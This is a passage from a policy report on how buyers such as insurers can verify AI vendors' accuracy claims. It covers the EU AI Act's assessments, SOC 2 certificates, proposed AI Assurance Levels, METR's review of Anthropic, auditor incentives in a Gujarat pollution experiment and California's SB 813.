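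In seven of the eight areas, the vendor does the assessment itself. The exception is biometrics, such as face recognition, where the vendor needs an outside body to do it unless the vendor fully applies the EU's official technical standards. AI in products that have their own safety laws, such as medical devices, follows the procedure in those laws, which often involves an outside body.

For most of the listed systems, then, vendors will do the assessment themselves, though false statements can bring heavy fines. Vendors must also state their system's accuracy in its instructions, which gives buyers a figure to test and question.

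Vendors will have some of the same discretion as New York's employers. A vendor can conclude that a tool in a listed area isn't high-risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task. The listed areas cover tools that set prices for life or health insurance, but probably not tools that summarise injury claims for a private insurer.

Lawmakers have postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the eight listed areas and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Until then, a buyer can ask for the documents a vendor is preparing, but the Act doesn't oblige the vendor to have them.

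### False comfort and shared work

Critics argue that certificates make buyers less careful. Chio, who runs Coverbase, which sells vendor-vetting software, writes in an opinion piece that procurement teams demand a SOC 2 report, relax when they get it and move on. Ontario's evaluators likewise didn't check whether the scribe vendors' security audits covered risks specific to AI. Neither example shows how often buyers would have tested more without a certificate.

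Payment arrangements are another reason for doubt, because an auditor that depends on the companies it examines may be reluctant to fail them. Wright and colleagues cite research on air-quality rules that found both regulated firms and outside auditors had fabricated data. The use of randomly generated applicant scores suggests that some AI audits are poor too, though the law's loose rules may explain this as well as the auditors' incentives do.

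The case for certificates is that they set a minimum standard and save work. If 200 customers would each need 40 hours to check a vendor's security, one good audit could replace up to 8,000 hours of largely identical work. Without a certificate, a small buyer might not check at all. In Ontario, some scribe vendors submitted no outside security audit. Requiring one would at least have made them produce it or drop out.

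An imperfect certificate can still help a buyer choose, as the unreliable accuracy labels did in the lemons-market experiment by Erlei and colleagues. But real certificates may be easier or harder for bad vendors to get than those labels were.

The argument that a shared audit saves buyers work is strongest for security, because a vendor's customers mostly depend on the same servers and staff. It is much weaker for accuracy, which can differ between an insurer with typed files and one with handwritten files. The criticism that SOC 2 reports give false comfort is therefore partly a criticism of buyers who treat them as evidence of accuracy, which the auditor never examined.

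An insurer can get most of the benefit of a vendor's audit by asking for the full report rather than relying on a logo on the vendor's website. It should check which product and period the report covers, who signed it, what the auditor excluded and whether any tests failed. If the report is sound, the insurer can skip most of its own security review and spend the time testing the AI system's summaries of the insurer's own files.

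## What stronger independent verification could add

Existing certificates and audits rarely show how often a tool will summarise an insurer's files wrongly, which is the figure the insurer most needs. An outside verifier with better access to vendors could estimate it more accurately. But the most detailed proposals for such verification focus mainly on dangerous AI rather than inaccurate software, so only parts of them would help a buyer.

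### What a shared verifier could do

An insurer that tests a summary tool sees only the files it sends and the summaries it gets back. A verifier with access to the vendor's internal records could also read the vendor's test results, its record of model changes and other customers' complaints. Suppose a tool summarises 92% of files correctly. If the vendor runs six tests of 100 files each, it has about a 70% chance of scoring at least 95% on one or more of them. The vendor could then advertise only its best score, but a verifier that saw all six results would know that the score had been selected.

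A verifier can also pool evidence from many customers. If a tool makes a disastrous error in one file in 1,000, an insurer that tests 250 files has a 22% chance of seeing at least one. If 20 insurers each contribute 250 graded files, the verifier has a 99% chance of seeing at least one and could then warn all of them. It could also pool the errors that staff notice in daily work.

Sharing a test also reduces the work each buyer has to do. If 20 insurers split the 500 hours of expert work needed for a 250-file test, each contributes 25 hours. Many customers' contracts restrict publishing the results, but the verifier could negotiate the right to do so.

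Keeping the test files secret is harder, because a hosted product sends them to the vendor. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, suggest sealed computing environments in which the company can't watch the tests and the auditor can't copy the model. The software group OpenMined has tried this with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, but only on small systems that weren't in production.

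A trade association of insurers could do much of this verification without a new law. It would still need vendors' permission to inspect their systems, and each insurer would be tempted to let the others pay.

### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much an auditor checked and how much it took on trust. The audits would cover "frontier" developers, whose systems are at most a year behind the best. Some of the paper's authors work for organisations that assess or insure AI and could benefit from demand for audits.

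| Level | Duration and access | What it should detect | What it could miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months, with API access and some internal documents | Glaring gaps between policies and documents, basic failures of safeguards | Gaps between documents and practice, any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months, with partial access to the systems' internals, logs, incident records and staff | Sloppy practices, selective use of favourable test results | Problems outside the sample, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
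| AAL-3, high | Several years, with full access to models, training data and relevant internal messages | Most concealment, changes that invalidate earlier findings | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous, with tamper-evident logs and surprise inspections | Deliberate deception, even small hidden training runs | Completely new ways of cheating | Several million dollars a year |

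At AAL-1, the auditor runs its own tests but largely accepts the company's statements about everything else. After three weeks, it might conclude that it has found no evidence that a system can reliably assist with new kinds of cyberattack.

At AAL-2, the auditor relies mainly on evidence it gathers itself. It repeats a sample of the company's internal tests, compares the model it was given with the one customers use, and interviews staff about how the company makes decisions in practice. The auditor still assumes that the company isn't actively deceiving it.

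An AAL-3 auditor can examine any system or decision, and the auditor's certificates lapse when something important changes. The company being audited isn't allowed to pay for the audit. At AAL-4, several independent teams assume that the company may be cheating and destroy samples of its hardware to look for tampering. Brundage and colleagues took this standard from arms control and think it might one day be used to verify an agreement between the United States and China.

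In January 2026 they considered AAL-1 achievable and expected AAL-2 to be achievable within months. They called AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible for now. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

### How far the levels apply to accuracy

The proposed audits concern safety and security, such as whether criminals could misuse a model or steal it. They also cover harm from an "unreliable performance profile," so wrong answers are partly in scope. But safety auditors mostly want to know whether a system could cause severe harm, while an insurer wants to know how often it makes ordinary mistakes on claim files. Although looking inside the model helps a lot with the safety question, suitable claim files and a good answer key matter more for measuring those mistakes.

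The audits would also examine companies like OpenAI rather than the small vendor that builds a summary tool on OpenAI's model. Brundage and colleagues warn against "abstraction errors", in which readers draw the wrong conclusion about the whole from an accurate audit of one part. An insurer would make this error if it treated a favourable audit of OpenAI as evidence that the vendor's tool summarises files accurately.

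Some of the methods would work well for products, though. A verifier could repeat a few of the vendor's past accuracy tests, chosen at random, and check that the product it tested is the one customers receive. It could also state what it took on trust and which changes would make its findings out of date. This would probably cost much less than auditing a whole frontier developer, because it covers one product and a narrower set of claims.

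### METR's assessment of Anthropic

From August to October 2026, METR, the non-profit that ran the trials with software developers, used inside access to check Anthropic's claims about how much AI was speeding up its research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR used the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff for over eleven weeks. It held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself.

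METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. Its main benchmark analysis gave a factor of 1.9, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of doing the analysis gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9.

Anthropic's public risk report in August described a significant speed-up, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read the private version. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

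In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but thinks it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. In May, METR (2026) had reviewed an earlier Anthropic report and found that the evidence did not adequately support the conclusion, partly because of weaknesses in a survey of how staff used the model.

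Inside access revealed uncertainty that Anthropic had left out of its public statement. A software vendor's internal test report may contain similar caveats that its sales brochure omits.

Readers can check little of METR's reasoning in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't public, and the report discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. METR could publish its main conclusions and indicate where redactions mattered, but readers have to trust its judgement on the rest.

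A test of a summary tool should need far fewer redactions, since an error rate and a set of grading rules reveal little about how to build the tool. A vendor might still want to hide a bad result, so a verifier could let vendors redact their methods but not their scores.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

A verifier that refuses fees still depends on the company for future access. METR took no payment from Anthropic but accepted free use of the company's models. METR is funded by donations and has a policy of disclosing conflicts of interest that it can't avoid. Its inquiry into an incident involving OpenAI's agents used about $400,000 of credits that OpenAI provided, according to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026).

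Most commercial auditors are in a weaker position because the companies they examine choose and pay them. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) tested a remedy in Gujarat, India, where certain industrial plants had to hire their own auditors for a yearly pollution audit. An auditor who reported illegal pollution therefore risked losing the client.

The two-year experiment covered 473 plants. About half kept the old system, and the rest, chosen at random, got a new one with four changes:

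- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- Auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool instead of a negotiated fee from the plant.
- A second team measured some of the same emissions again, a procedure called back-checking.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors often reported readings just below the legal limit. They reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in the air, but the researchers' own measurements showed that 59% did. Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report a plant as compliant. The plants then cut their pollution by about a fifth of a standard deviation on average, with the largest cuts among the worst polluters.

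This is strong evidence that auditors' incentives affect what they report, and that honest reports can change how audited companies behave. The experiment can't fully separate the effects of the four changes because the same plants got all of them. The plants also faced a regulator that could punish them, whereas a software vendor with a bad score might only lose some sales.

AI vendors could pay into a similar pool, which would fund a randomly assigned testing firm and a second firm to regrade a fifth of the files. Back-checks would be less clear-cut than in Gujarat, because experts can honestly disagree about whether a summary is wrong. But over many files, they would still reveal a testing firm that favoured its clients, because its mistakes would mostly benefit the vendor.

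### California's verification organisations

SB 813, which California's governor signed on 9 September 2026, creates a category of state-approved AI auditors called independent verification organisations. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the office of the bill's author, Senator McNerney. The state's Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to publish the approval criteria, so buyers can't yet hire an approved organisation. A companion law, AB 1405, sets up a state registry of AI auditors, according to CIO Dive.

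The law, in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), requires the agency to consider whether an applicant has enough technical expertise and is independent of the companies it assesses. The agency must also develop procedures for suspending organisations, for example over conflicts of interest or false statements in audit reports. No company has to undergo an audit, and approving an auditor doesn't mean the state endorses any AI system.

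An approved organisation may charge the company it assesses market rates, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. This rules out the most obvious conflict of interest but not the one in Gujarat, where a plant could hire a more lenient auditor next time. The law doesn't require random assignment, central payment or back-checks, though the agency could make up for some of these gaps in its criteria.

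Lawmakers also narrowed what the audits cover. An earlier version defined them as checks on whether a system met minimum requirements for "safety, efficacy, reliability, or security" under state law. In the final version, an audit assesses the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. Such an audit might confirm that a vendor monitors its summary tool but not measure how often the tool is wrong. An insurer could still hire an approved organisation to test the tool's accuracy, and would at least know that somebody had checked the organisation's independence.

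Companies also have less reason to volunteer than under earlier versions of the bill. One version would have had courts presume that the developer of a certified system had taken reasonable care, unless the injured person showed otherwise. Under the final law, an audit is relevant evidence but doesn't settle the case. Fewer vendors may therefore seek audits, but a customer harmed by a certified product has a better chance in court than under that earlier version. The California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026) names Fathom as the source of the bill, and a member of Fathom also co-wrote the paper by Brundage and colleagues.

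### Bodies that run trials

Ho and colleagues focus more on whether AI improves the work of the organisation that buys it. They describe a randomised trial in Colorado of an AI tool that helped staff establish the facts in claims for unemployment benefits. Staff with the tool were no faster than the control group, although they liked it and results were better than in earlier periods. An agency that relied on feedback and a before-and-after comparison would probably have judged the tool a success. The trial also suggested that the tool may make different reviewers' work more consistent, a benefit that measuring speed alone would not show.

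Ho and colleagues' main model for such work is MDRC, a non-profit founded in the 1970s with money from the Ford Foundation and federal agencies. It ran randomised trials of social programmes and followed participants for years. An "MDRC for AI" would set standards for evaluation, run trials and phased introductions, and follow systems after deployment. A charitable AI Evaluation Fund could pay the initial costs, which agencies struggle to cover from their ordinary budgets.

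Governments could also run a small central team that evaluates programmes for many agencies. Starting in 2015, the US Office of Evaluation Sciences completed more than 120 evaluations, partly by borrowing experts from universities and elsewhere. It no longer exists under the second Trump administration, which suggests that even an efficient public evaluator can be politically vulnerable.

Requiring evaluation without paying for it achieves little. A 2018 law requires federal agencies to plan evaluations of their programmes. The Department of Homeland Security reported 26 AI uses affecting people's rights in 2024, but its 2025 evaluation plan didn't mention AI. The Treasury has fewer than five full-time evaluators among its more than 100,000 employees.

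Ho and colleagues also propose that lawmakers make bans on testing unenforceable in contracts where a public body buys AI that affects people's rights or safety. Lawmakers could also make clear that agencies may share test results with outside evaluators they hire. These changes would cost almost nothing, but private buyers would still have to negotiate such rights themselves.

### Objections to outside verification

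A shared test can't predict how well a tool will do on each buyer's own work. Epic's sepsis model, for example, required very different alarm thresholds at different hospitals. But a verifier can publish separate results for each type of file, which each buyer can weight by its own mix. If a tool makes errors on 2% of typed files and 40% of handwritten ones, an insurer with 1% handwritten files can expect an overall error rate of about 2.4%, and an insurer with 20% can expect about 9.6%.

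The first insurer can then check the prediction on 50 random files of its own. If the prediction is right, the insurer has only a 3% chance of seeing four or more errors. If the tool is actually wrong on 10% of the insurer's files, the chance is 75%. The insurer still has to do some testing, but on 50 files rather than 250.

Audits also go out of date. METR's assessment took eleven weeks, and OpenAI had a newer version of GPT-6 Astra within about two months of Astra's release. Brundage and colleagues propose repeating each check as often as its subject changes. They recommend reviewing a company's management once or twice a year, examining major releases as they happen and monitoring a model's behaviour automatically. A product verifier could likewise rerun its test files for every major release and withdraw the old score until it has a new one.

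High costs could favour large vendors. An AAL-1 audit would take 15% to 30% of yearly revenue for a company with $2 million in sales, but a trivial share of OpenAI's. This is a strong argument against imposing developer audits on small software companies. An accuracy test is cheaper, and once experts have written the answers for 250 files, the verifier can reuse them to test every vendor in the market. A good result could also help an unknown vendor more than a large one, which can already rely on its reputation.

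Ho and colleagues consider the objection that evaluation slows innovation. They accept that evaluation can turn into procedure for its own sake, but argue that it would lead vendors to compete more on performance and less on marketing, which could spread useful tools faster. They don't measure either effect.

Competition may do better than any auditor for products that users can judge themselves, but an insurer can't switch to a more accurate summary tool if it doesn't know how many injuries each one leaves out. Published tests can strengthen competition in markets where buyers lack this kind of information. Epic released a revised sepsis model the year after outside researchers published poor results for the first. It may have been working on the new version anyway, but hospitals that read the study had a reason to ask for one.
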